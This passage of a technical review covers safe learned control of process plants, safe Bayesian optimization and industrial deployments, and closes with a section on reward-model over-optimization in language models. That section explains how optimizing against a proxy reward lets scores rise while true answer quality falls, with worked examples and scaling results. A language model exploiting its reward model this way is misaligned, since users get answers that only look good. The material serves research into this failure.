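where a₋₁ is the previous action. The last term discourages abrupt moves. The function φ comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded pair of state and action and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar pairs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a measure of distance from the records. In effect, φ turns a validity domain into a gradual penalty.

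They also avoid the accumulating overestimate by fitting Q to the total reward that followed each recorded action, with no maximization in the target. But Q then reflects the reward earned with the old controllers choosing all later actions, which may be less than the new controller could achieve.

The result depends on the penalty weight λ₁. Suppose the one-variable plant has no safety limit and has always run near u = 1, and the learned value overestimates the true profit, 6u − 2u², by 1.5(u − 1)². The penalty for moving away from the recorded operating data is λ₁(u − 1)².

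| λ₁ | Feed chosen | Value predicted by Q | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 5.11 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 4.19 | 4.17 |

Without the penalty, the controller exploits the simulator's error and chooses a feed that earns nothing. A penalty weight of 10 keeps it close to past operation, where it achieves only a small part of the available gain. The ideal weight here is 1.5, equal to the size of the error, but the error cannot be estimated from the records because they contain no data from the feeds where it matters.

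Durkin and colleagues tested the method on a polymer reactor's start-up and on a grade change in a paper machine. In both, it beat implicit Q-learning, and its average score was higher than that of the best recorded run. This is encouraging for a method without a process model, but the reactor's records came from simple controllers running at 30% to 100% of their standard gains, not from human experts or MPC, and a polyethylene producer has reported 25% to 50% shorter grade changes with MPC and real-time optimization.

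### What the policies were tested on

All the plants in these studies were simulations, including the one that the lutein study calls the real process.

| Simulated process | Source of training experience | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment culture and two-reaction reactor | Equations with random parameters | The same equations and parameter ranges |
| Pigment culture, equations unknown | Gaussian process from 8 simulated batches | Not stated |
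| Lutein culture | Gaussian process from 32 simulated batches | The equations behind the batches |
| Polymerization reactor | Records of 300 simulated runs | The simulator behind the records |
| Reactor start-up and paper machine | Records of simulated runs | The simulators behind the records |

Only the lutein study clearly measured the gap between a policy's score on a fitted model and its score on the process that generated the data, and did so with its protections in place. None of the studies trained an unprotected policy on a simulator with deliberately wrong equations and then measured how far it exceeded the true limits. Exploitation of simulator errors follows from how training works, but its size in process control remains largely unmeasured.

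Before a policy reaches a plant, engineers can test it in a second simulator with different equations and a different numerical solver, and compare the scores. A large drop would suggest that the policy depends on something peculiar to the first simulator. A small drop is weaker evidence that the policy will work on the plant, since both simulators may leave out the same physics.

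## Safe Bayesian optimization on a running plant

Bayesian optimization searches for the best operating point by running trials on the plant itself, choosing each one with a statistical model fitted to the earlier trials. It needs no simulator, so there are no simulator errors to exploit. But a badly chosen trial can violate a plant constraint. The safe variant tests only points that the statistical model predicts are safe, so safety depends on whether the model's uncertainty estimate is right.

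### Choosing the next trial

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. An acquisition function scores each candidate point by combining its predicted value with its uncertainty. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best profit so far is 4. A candidate with predicted profit 4.05 and standard deviation 0.02 has an expected improvement of 0.05. Another with predicted profit 4.00 and standard deviation 0.20 has an expected improvement of 0.08, so the algorithm tries the second.

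This preference for uncertain points makes the search efficient, but it can also push the plant past a limit. Constrained Bayesian optimization also models the limits but allows violations during the search. Safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial to respect the limits with high probability. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) gives the example of a reactor temperature that must never exceed a critical threshold.

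### One step of SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the best-known safe algorithm, SafeOpt. They had medical treatment in mind, and their version used a single function as both objective and constraint. Later versions fit one Gaussian process to the cost and one to each limit. A point u is certified if, for every limit,

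μ(u) + βσ(u) ≤ the limit,

where μ is the predicted value, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the degree of caution. Each trial then has four steps:

1. Find all the certified points, starting from at least one point that the engineers already know to be safe.
2. Among these, mark the points that could still be the best, given their uncertainty.
3. Mark the points where a measurement could enlarge the safe set.
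4. Run the plant at the most uncertain marked point and refit the models.

In the one-variable plant, the heat release is u² and must not exceed 1. Suppose the plant has run only at u₁ = 0.8, with a measured heat of y = 0.64 and negligible noise. Before any measurement, the Gaussian process has a mean of m = 1 and a standard deviation of s = 0.5 everywhere. After one measurement it predicts

μ(u) = m + r(y − m) and σ(u) = s√(1 − r²), with r = exp(−(u − u₁)²/(2ℓ²)).

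The correlation r falls from 1 at the measured point toward 0 with distance. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls, and so how far from that point the measurement is informative. With ℓ = 0.5 and β = 2, the pessimistic heat estimate reaches 1 at a feed of 0.975. Because the formula is symmetric, the certified range extends down only to 0.625, even though every feed below 0.8 is safe.

Suppose the plant then runs at 0.97. The predicted heat there is 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.165, so the pessimistic estimate is 0.99. The real heat is 0.94, and profit rises from 3.52 to 3.94, out of a possible 4. Refitting with both measurements extends the safe set to about 0.995, so a second step raises profit to 3.99 without breaking the limit.

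### What the guarantee assumes

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, SafeOpt breaks no limit and eventually comes close to the best point it can reach. "Reach" matters here, because the algorithm cannot cross an unsafe region to a better safe one beyond it. The proof has these conditions:

- The starting point is safe.
- The kernel, the formula that gives the correlation between points, suits the function, including its length scale.
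- The engineers know a bound B on the function's complexity.
- The measurement noise has a known bound.
- The function's slope has a known bound, which the original version also uses to certify points.

In the third condition, complexity means the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions formed by adding weighted, overlapping kernel bumps. A function that bends more sharply than is typical for the kernel has a larger norm.

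The proof sets β by

β² = 2B² + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and γ measures how much t measurements could reveal about the function. At the tenth trial with δ = 1%, β is at least 314 even if γ is only 1. With that value, the first step in the example would shrink from 0.17 to 0.001. Published implementations have therefore used fixed values of 2, 3 or 4, which the proof does not cover.

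Newer formulas give much smaller values of β but still require B. Measurements alone provide only a lower bound on B. In the example, the simplest function through the first measurement has a norm of 0.72, and the simplest function through both measurements has a norm of 1.85. The next measurement could raise this lower bound again.

### How a wrong length scale certifies an unsafe point

In the example, the distance certified by the first measurement is proportional to the length scale.

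| Length scale ℓ | Highest certified feed | Real heat there (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.24 |

With a length scale of 1, the pessimistic estimate at a feed of 1.15 is still within the limit, but the plant would exceed it by 32%. The algorithm would discover this only by running there. SafeOpt also tends to choose such points, because the most uncertain certified points are usually at the edge of the safe set, where certification depends most on the length scale. Model error therefore still affects where the optimizer runs the plant, through the uncertainty estimate.

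Engineers usually estimate the length scale from the data. At the start of a search, all the data come from near the safe point, where even a reaction close to runaway may look smooth. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites a 2019 study that reported safety violations caused by wrong settings of this kind.

### Testing the safety of SafeOpt

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how often SafeOpt fails when its assumptions don't hold. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and ran every version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. They scored performance by how much of the gap between the safety threshold and the function's maximum a run closed on average.

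| Version | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation | Violations, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proven β, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proven β, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Proven β, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Slope bound only | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

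An engineer optimizes a single function, the plant, so the worst-function column matters more than the average. With β fixed at 2, more than a quarter of the runs on one function broke the limit. Using the correct norm bound removed the violations, but nearly a third of the runs could not start. Overestimating the bound by a factor of two kept two-thirds of the runs from starting.

Fiedler and colleagues also tried a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function, so at least one figure is wrong, though either would be far above the 1% failure rate they had set.

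They conclude that nobody can currently derive a norm bound from realistic engineering knowledge. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), is the last row of the table. It certifies a point u from a measurement y at u′ if

y + E + L|u − u′| ≤ the limit,

where E is the largest possible noise and L is the steepest possible slope. This is essentially the slope rule of Bunin and colleagues with an allowance for noise. The Gaussian process only chooses among certified points, so a wrong length scale can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

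In the one-variable plant with negligible noise, L = 3 gives the same first move as the slope rule, from 0.8 to 0.92. If L were wrongly set to 1.5, LoSBO could raise the feed to 1.04, where the heat is 8% over the limit. The guarantee still depends on prior knowledge, but engineers can judge a maximum slope more easily than an RKHS norm. The test favored LoSBO in this respect, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope bound from the true function and added only 10%. They also have no proof that LoSBO always finds the best reachable point.

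### Estimating the bound or accepting violations

Some later work tries to make the norm bound usable. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the norm from samples, using 50 data points in one illustration. Collecting that many would take about 17 days on a plant that needs eight hours to settle. Fiedler and colleagues raise a related objection to estimating slopes from data, because the measurements used for the estimate already have to be safe.

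Other methods accept some violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes no assumptions about the constraint function and keeps the violation rate below a chosen value. A 5% rate over 50 trials would permit two violations, which might be acceptable for product purity but not for an explosion limit. *VABO* (2021) targets systems such as vapor-compression cycles, used in refrigeration, where a small, brief violation does little harm.

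### Applications to processes

Safe Bayesian optimization has been used on physical equipment outside the chemical industry. Fiedler and colleagues cite its use in tuning a particle accelerator. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study of isotope separation, an application closer to process plants. That study reported about 80% fewer constraint violations, which is a large improvement but falls short of SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee of near-complete safety.

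*ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) avoids certification by combining Bayesian optimization with feedback. Simple controllers hold the constrained quantities at setpoints, and the optimizer searches over those setpoints instead of the plant's inputs. In the one-variable plant, it would choose a heat setpoint between 0 and 1, and a controller would adjust the feed to reach it. Every candidate is within the limit once the plant settles, whatever the length scale. Krishnamoorthy reports that the method can achieve zero cumulative constraint violation on the simulated Williams-Otto reactor. Like other feedback schemes, it needs an accurate online measurement of each limited quantity.

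Esfahani and Velni (2025), in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, tuned a model predictive controller for a simulated stirred-tank reactor with a heat-releasing reaction. Several coefficients in the controller's model were wrong by 10% to 20%. Instead of correcting the model, they adjusted the controller's parameters, including its cost function, over 600 episodes of three minutes each. Reinforcement learning estimated how the cost would respond to each parameter. Bayesian optimization then chose new parameters by weighing four objectives:

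- the operating cost,
- the size of the cost gradient, which should be zero at an optimum,
- any rise in the estimated future cost between episodes,
- a measure of instability.

The combined method quickly matched the performance of a controller with a perfect model. Bayesian optimization alone came close, while reinforcement learning alone took about 350 episodes and ended up less accurate. The 600 episodes add up to 30 hours of operation, which is short for a plant, but each episode started from random initial conditions that a real reactor would take time to reproduce.

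Although the method is described as safe in the title, it has no certified safe set. Instead, it adds a large penalty to the cost for each violation, and the study does not count violations during learning. The targets were also well inside most limits, for example 433 K in a permitted range of 400 to 480 K, so the controller had little to gain from crossing them.

### Many variables

SafeOpt checks every point on a grid. With 100 values per variable, three variables give a million points, and the five variables of the vinyl acetate process give ten billion. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical for more than about three variables. Their extension of LoSBO needs no grid, because its safe set is a union of balls around the tested points, and gradient methods can search each ball.

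*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reduces computation by treating the points near the safe set's boundary as the ones that could enlarge it. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts a point if its optimistic constraint estimate is within the limit. This rule is meant for applications that can tolerate a substantial risk of violation at each trial. After the first measurement in the one-variable example, it would permit every feed, because the predicted heat never exceeds 1.

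### Drift during the search

SafeOpt assumes the function stays fixed, and it never removes a point from its safe set. Twenty trials at eight hours each take almost a week, during which a heat exchanger can foul or the feed can change. If the heat release of the one-variable plant rose by 10%, a feed of 0.97 would put the plant 3.5% over the limit, even though SafeOpt had tested that feed and found it safe.

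Engineers could discount older measurements and let the safe set shrink, but the original proof does not cover this change. If the shrinking set excluded the current operating point, the plant would need a fallback that is safe under the new conditions. del Rio Chanona and colleagues also say that changing optima complicate methods that combine RTO with this kind of search.

### Unsafe transients between safe points

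Sui and colleagues restrict their method to problems in which one decision does not affect the state in which the next begins. A plant does not meet this condition because it must move between steady states. When the feed of the one-variable plant moves from 0.8 to 0.97, its heat release settles 0.30 higher. If the heat release overshoots that rise by 30% before settling, it peaks at 1.03 and breaks the limit, even though both steady states are safe.

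Engineers could record the peak of each transition and model it with a separate Gaussian process. However, the peak depends on the starting point as well as the destination, so the model needs twice as many inputs. They can also ramp the feed slowly, but this lengthens the search and gives the plant more time to drift. Fiedler and colleagues mention versions of safe Bayesian optimization for dynamic systems that can switch to a backup controller, which must be able to bring the plant back before it reaches the limit.

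## How learned controllers in operating plants were kept off their limits

Companies have used learned models to run data-center cooling, a distillation column and coal-fired boilers. In each documented case the plant kept its existing control system, and engineers restricted what the learned controller could change.

### Four deployments

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-center staff. DeepMind announced that the system cut the cooling bill by 40%. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, a reposted press article, reports that extra neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep any change from taking a data center past its operating limits. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that staff decided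 whether to apply each recommendation.

Staff at Google's data centers found it too much work to carry out an AI system's cooling recommendations by hand, so in 2018 Google gave the system direct control at several of them. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the energy use of many combinations of settings, and sends the best permitted one to the plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) gives the details.

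In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus and the other a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so they trained ten neural networks on plant records to predict energy use and 24 constrained quantities, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes. Every five minutes, the controller scored about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings.

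*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this trial as reinforcement learning but not Google's data-center controller, because there is no public primary source for that controller. Luo and colleagues call the two algorithms similar. However they are classified, both controllers can exploit model errors because they search a learned model for the action with the lowest predicted cost.

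The third deployment is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials distills butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level in a column while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, trained a policy on a simulator built from plant data. For six months operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted ones by hand. The policy then ran the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. It has been in routine use for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

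At four coal-fired power stations in China, a learned policy recommends settings for coal mills, air valves and fans, and operators make the changes. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained the policy on one to two years of records from each plant and on simulated data from a neural network fitted to the same records.

Some safeguards at these plants make the controller less likely to act on a wrong prediction, while others only limit the damage when it does.

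| Safeguard | Where | Effect on model error |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new plant data | Buildings, column, coal plants | Reduces it |
| Testing the model's predicted slopes | Buildings | Detects it before use |
| Discarding uncertain actions | Data centers, buildings | Avoids it where the model's uncertainty is high |
| Penalizing unfamiliar conditions | Coal plants | Avoids it far from the records |
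| Narrow ranges and a second check | Data centers, buildings | None; limits the damage |
| Slow switching of equipment | Buildings | None; limits the damage |
| Return to the previous controller | Data centers, buildings, column | None; ends the damage |

### Safeguards against wrong predictions

Luo and colleagues had records from a previous controller that followed fixed rules, so many settings had varied little. A network could predict energy use well from weather and cooling demand alone, and its predictions often hardly changed when the settings did. The refitted Williams-Otto model had a similar fault. It matched the plant's outputs but wrongly predicted how profit would change with the settings.

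The team therefore checked the model's slopes, meaning how its predictions changed with each setting. They collected a few dozen relationships that engineers knew or that the records confirmed. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs about 700 kW of cooling, but less when it needs 2,800 kW. They changed one setting at a time in the model and compared the predicted response with the expected one. They decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by the average mismatch, and accepted a larger prediction error if the slopes improved.

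Some slopes stayed wrong until the team trained the networks only on data from the learned controller's operation, although the fixed rules had produced about ten times as much. The controller tried a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time. The team retrained the networks every day, so if an optimistic error led the controller to a bad setting, the next day's training data included measurements from that setting.

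Google's system discards actions in which it has low confidence. The version for buildings does this for each constrained quantity by requiring

μ + σ ≤ the limit,

where μ is the average prediction of the ten networks and σ is the standard deviation between them. This is a back-off of one standard deviation, which covers 84% of normally distributed errors for an action chosen in advance. It probably covers less for an action picked from 100,000 candidates. Networks trained on the same data can also share an error, and σ does not include it.

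Zhan and colleagues applied their safeguards during training. They added small random changes to the inputs of each simulated step and discarded the step if the simulator's output varied too much. For the remaining steps, they estimated how densely the plant records covered that combination of conditions and settings. Where the density p was below a threshold l, they divided the reward by 1 + κ(l − p). With κ = 5, the value in their benchmark tests, a density 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward.

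The density penalty works like a gradual validity domain. The first test detects a simulator whose predictions change abruptly, but not one that is smooth and wrong. In the one-variable plant, the straight-line heat model 0.8u responds equally to a small change in u at every feed. If it passes the test at u = 0.8, where it is right, it also passes at u = 1.25, where the real heat is 56% over the limit.

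At Yokkaichi, engineers compared the policy's behavior with plant data and their own knowledge of the process, and retrained the policy if they could not explain an action. How well the policy tolerates changes to the plant is less clear. A press release from Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials (Yokogawa, 2023) reports that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. If both describe the same shutdown, they conflict, and there is much less evidence that the policy tolerates plant changes.

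### Safeguards that limit the damage

The one-variable plant illustrates how these two kinds of safeguard differ. It starts at a feed of 0.8 with the heat model 0.8u. Suppose that after each move the plant settles and an instrument measures the heat.

| Safeguard | Highest feed reached | Heat there (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Feed never above 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Steps of 0.05, old controller returns if heat exceeds 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
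| Steps of 0.05, old controller returns if heat exceeds 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steps of 0.05, model refitted after each step | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Handing back control at 0.95 and refitting the model both keep the plant within its limit. But after a handback the model is still wrong, so the controller would approach the limit the same way if someone switched it back on. With refitting, the refitted model stops the feed at 1. The small steps matter in both cases because they give the measurements time to arrive before the plant goes far over the limit.

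Google narrowed the range in which its system could optimize and accepted smaller savings. It also checks each action twice, first in the cloud against the operators' list of constraints and then against the local control system's own list. The second check catches a setting outside its permitted range or a software fault, but it cannot correct a wrong prediction of the next hour's temperature unless the local system makes a better one.

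Luo and colleagues make the same distinction between constraints. Their controller could satisfy its 59 constraints on settings with certainty, because it chose those settings itself. Satisfying the 24 constraints on measured quantities depended on the networks' predictions, and the team did not guarantee it.

They also used fixed rules instead of the learned model for the slowest decision, how many chillers to run. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so that decision requires a two-hour forecast. With the rules in place, the networks had to predict only 15 minutes ahead.

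Control returned to the old rules automatically if the controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either partner could also switch the controller off, and the building-management company, Trane, had to switch it back on by hand. At Yokkaichi the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic shutdown devices) stayed active, and operators could stop the policy at any time.

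These arrangements also keep regulatory loops in place for tasks that learned controllers do not handle reliably. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently ensure stability or remove steady offsets from a setpoint, and they consider it necessary to combine it with established control methods.

### Violations and interventions

The building trial provides the most information about broken limits. The learned controller met the constraints on measured quantities most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Others conflicted, leaving no permitted action. The team and Trane then rewrote or relaxed them. Facility managers had never had to state their limits as inequalities, and many of the difficulties came from the stated limits rather than the model.

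In one case the controller used a disagreement between two sensors to run right up to a limit. The supply water, measured in the main pipe, must not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C). One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor, so the controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction, which it is if the pipe sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads 2 °F low, the water is over its limit, and no safeguard that uses the same reading would detect it.

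During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators never took over from the policy, and the column made no off-specification product. Several operators phoned to ask whether they should stop the policy, because it moved the valves in unexpected ways. The policy holds the liquid level within 5% of its target, but the staff would like 2%.

Zhan and colleagues report that the coal plants operated safely, but they don't give a count of violations. Their training method adds up weighted penalties for load, pressure and temperature and keeps the expected total below a threshold. This is weaker protection than a limit on each quantity, because a small excess in one can be offset by lower penalties on the others. The operators who apply the policy's recommendations are therefore the main protection for each separate limit.

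### Deployments from 2025 and 2026

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that controls the heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The policy switches two gas engines, a boiler and a heat store to supply heat cheaply. It trained on a physics-based simulator that researchers had calibrated with plant data. On the real network it ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation, a kind of result that is rarely published.

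The simulator's total electricity and gas figures were off by 6% and 5% over two days of validation. Several calibrated parameters were at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests that they were compensating for errors elsewhere in the model or in the measurements. An error of 5% can hide a saving of similar size or create a false one. The shortfall is consistent with a policy that exploited simulator errors, but Lademann and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

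The policy could choose only among three options for each device, 81 combinations in all, and a gas engine had to run for at least three hours once started. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its range, 45 to 85 °C during production, fixed rules took over until it was back in range. The policy then resumed automatically, so it could repeat the same mistake unless someone retrained it.

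*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report of 14% to 21% energy savings in production data centers from a policy trained offline on records.

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system for a membrane-filtration pilot at a municipal water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. The system only predicts sensor readings, so it cannot push the plant over a limit. The researchers wanted a model of the plant on which to tune the system's learning settings before live use. Neural-network models of some sensors broke down after 50 to 100 predicted steps. A model that looks up the most similar recorded moments and replays what followed did better, and for membrane pressure it produced realistic sequences of 30,000 steps. Because it only replays records, it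 cannot generate conditions the plant has never recorded, which removes one source of false rewards but also means it cannot predict what would happen at operating points outside the records.

### How far the results can be trusted

The reported savings come from the organizations that built or sold the controllers, and the baselines differ widely.

Google's direct control improved on the data centers' historical performance by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. One of Google's operators said the system had learned to exploit winter conditions, so part of the rise could be seasonal, and Gasparik and colleagues describe no correction for weather. According to the digital-twin study, the earlier 40% figure has been criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

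The building trial has the best design. The learned controller and the old rules alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. Engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand, which made them a stronger baseline. The learned controller used 13% less energy than the old rules at the commercial building and 9% less on the campus.

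Savings were largest in cool weather at low demand and smallest when the equipment ran close to capacity. Some of the savings came from a better balance between cooling-tower fans and chillers, and the optimal balance lies away from the equipment's limits. The trial is therefore better evidence of efficient operation with capacity to spare than of safe operation at a capacity limit.

The policy's reported 40% reduction in steam at Yokkaichi is relative to manual valve adjustment and covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. The companies had no automatic baseline because conventional automatic control had not managed the task.

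The coal-plant figures are the weakest. Tests lasted one to two hours, with no parallel run under the old practice. Zhan and colleagues report the largest increase in combustion efficiency over the starting value, which was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points in six tests. Reporting the largest increase overstates the gain because of the optimizer's curse. If efficiency only varied randomly around a constant mean, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 60 independent, normally distributed readings would average 0.46 points above that mean. Exhaust temperature and unburned carbon also fell in several tests, so there may have been a real gain, but its size is uncertain.

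None of the deployments shows which safeguard mattered. Luo and colleagues write that they could not assess each one because they would have had to run different controllers side by side for long enough to cover changes in weather and demand. Zhan and colleagues compared stricter and looser filters, but only on a simulated running robot, so the right setting for a boiler remains unknown. In those tests, a looser filter on the simulator helped when the training data were varied and hurt when they were narrow.

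Companies also have little reason to report on a controller that failed or that operators switched off. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that deployment evidence has not kept pace with the algorithms. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) argues that learned controllers rarely reach production in safety-critical processes because operators have no test with a known error rate for deciding whether to use one. It proposes a rule for deploying, deferring or rejecting a trained policy, with conventional control as the fallback. The rule's statistical guarantee holds only within a specified range of operating stresses.

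ENEOS reports more than four years without model-related problems, but rare failures remain possible. If serious failures occurred at random at a constant rate, four years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months. That guarantee is far too weak for an explosion limit, which is why the column still has its interlocks.

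## Comparison with the over-optimization of reward models

Companies that train language models have a problem similar to that of a plant run on a surrogate. They want answers that people judge to be good, but they cannot have people judge every answer during training. They therefore train a reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgements, and optimize the language model against its score. In over-optimization, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

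### How a rising score can hide falling quality

To build a reward model, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the network until answers with higher scores are the ones people tend to prefer. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It usually includes a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model,

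KL = Σₓ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)],

where p₀(x) and p(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after training. The divergence is zero if training has changed nothing.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each, one with a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, the other with a true quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score, 0.64. Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each probability by exp(b × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where b is the optimization pressure, which grows as the penalty weakens.

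| Pressure b | KL divergence | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 300 | 3.51 | 0.639 | 0.429 |

Moderate pressure replaces the mediocre common answer with the good one. Stronger pressure then replaces the good answer with the rare bad one, because the bad one scores 0.02 higher. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

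### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels. A large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed

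- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the factor is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

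Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, ending the optimization sooner without improving the gold score reached at a given divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for the curve also fits methods that train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

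### More comparisons and repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating each answer's true reward as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Whatever the training method, the average gain is then at most

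σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They also chose n at the peak of the gold score, which a company without a gold model could not do.

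Fresh labels also help because they come from the answers the optimized model now gives. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labeling, reward modeling and optimization four times, again with a gold model as judge. After one round, the gold score turned negative at a KL divergence of around 200. Later rounds avoided this collapse, but improvement slowed after the third round and some over-optimization remained. The most reliable method pooled all the labels and restarted from the original language model each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization.

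### Matching the parts

Some sources connect the two fields. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of methods for finding new designs from existing data, uses "objective (or reward) hacking" for what can happen when a search leaves the region where its surrogate has data. *OPERA* (2026) applies the idea to optical experiments and counts score increases that bring no physical improvement. The more specific comparison with a process plant is an argument by analogy.

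| Process plant | Language model |
|---|---|
| Operating point | Probabilities of the possible answers |
| Profit predicted by a surrogate | Score from the reward model |
| Measured profit and limits | Human judgement |
| Trust region | Limit or penalty on KL divergence |
| Spread between an ensemble's predictions | Spread between several reward models' scores |
| Refitting at the new operating point | New labels on the latest model's answers |

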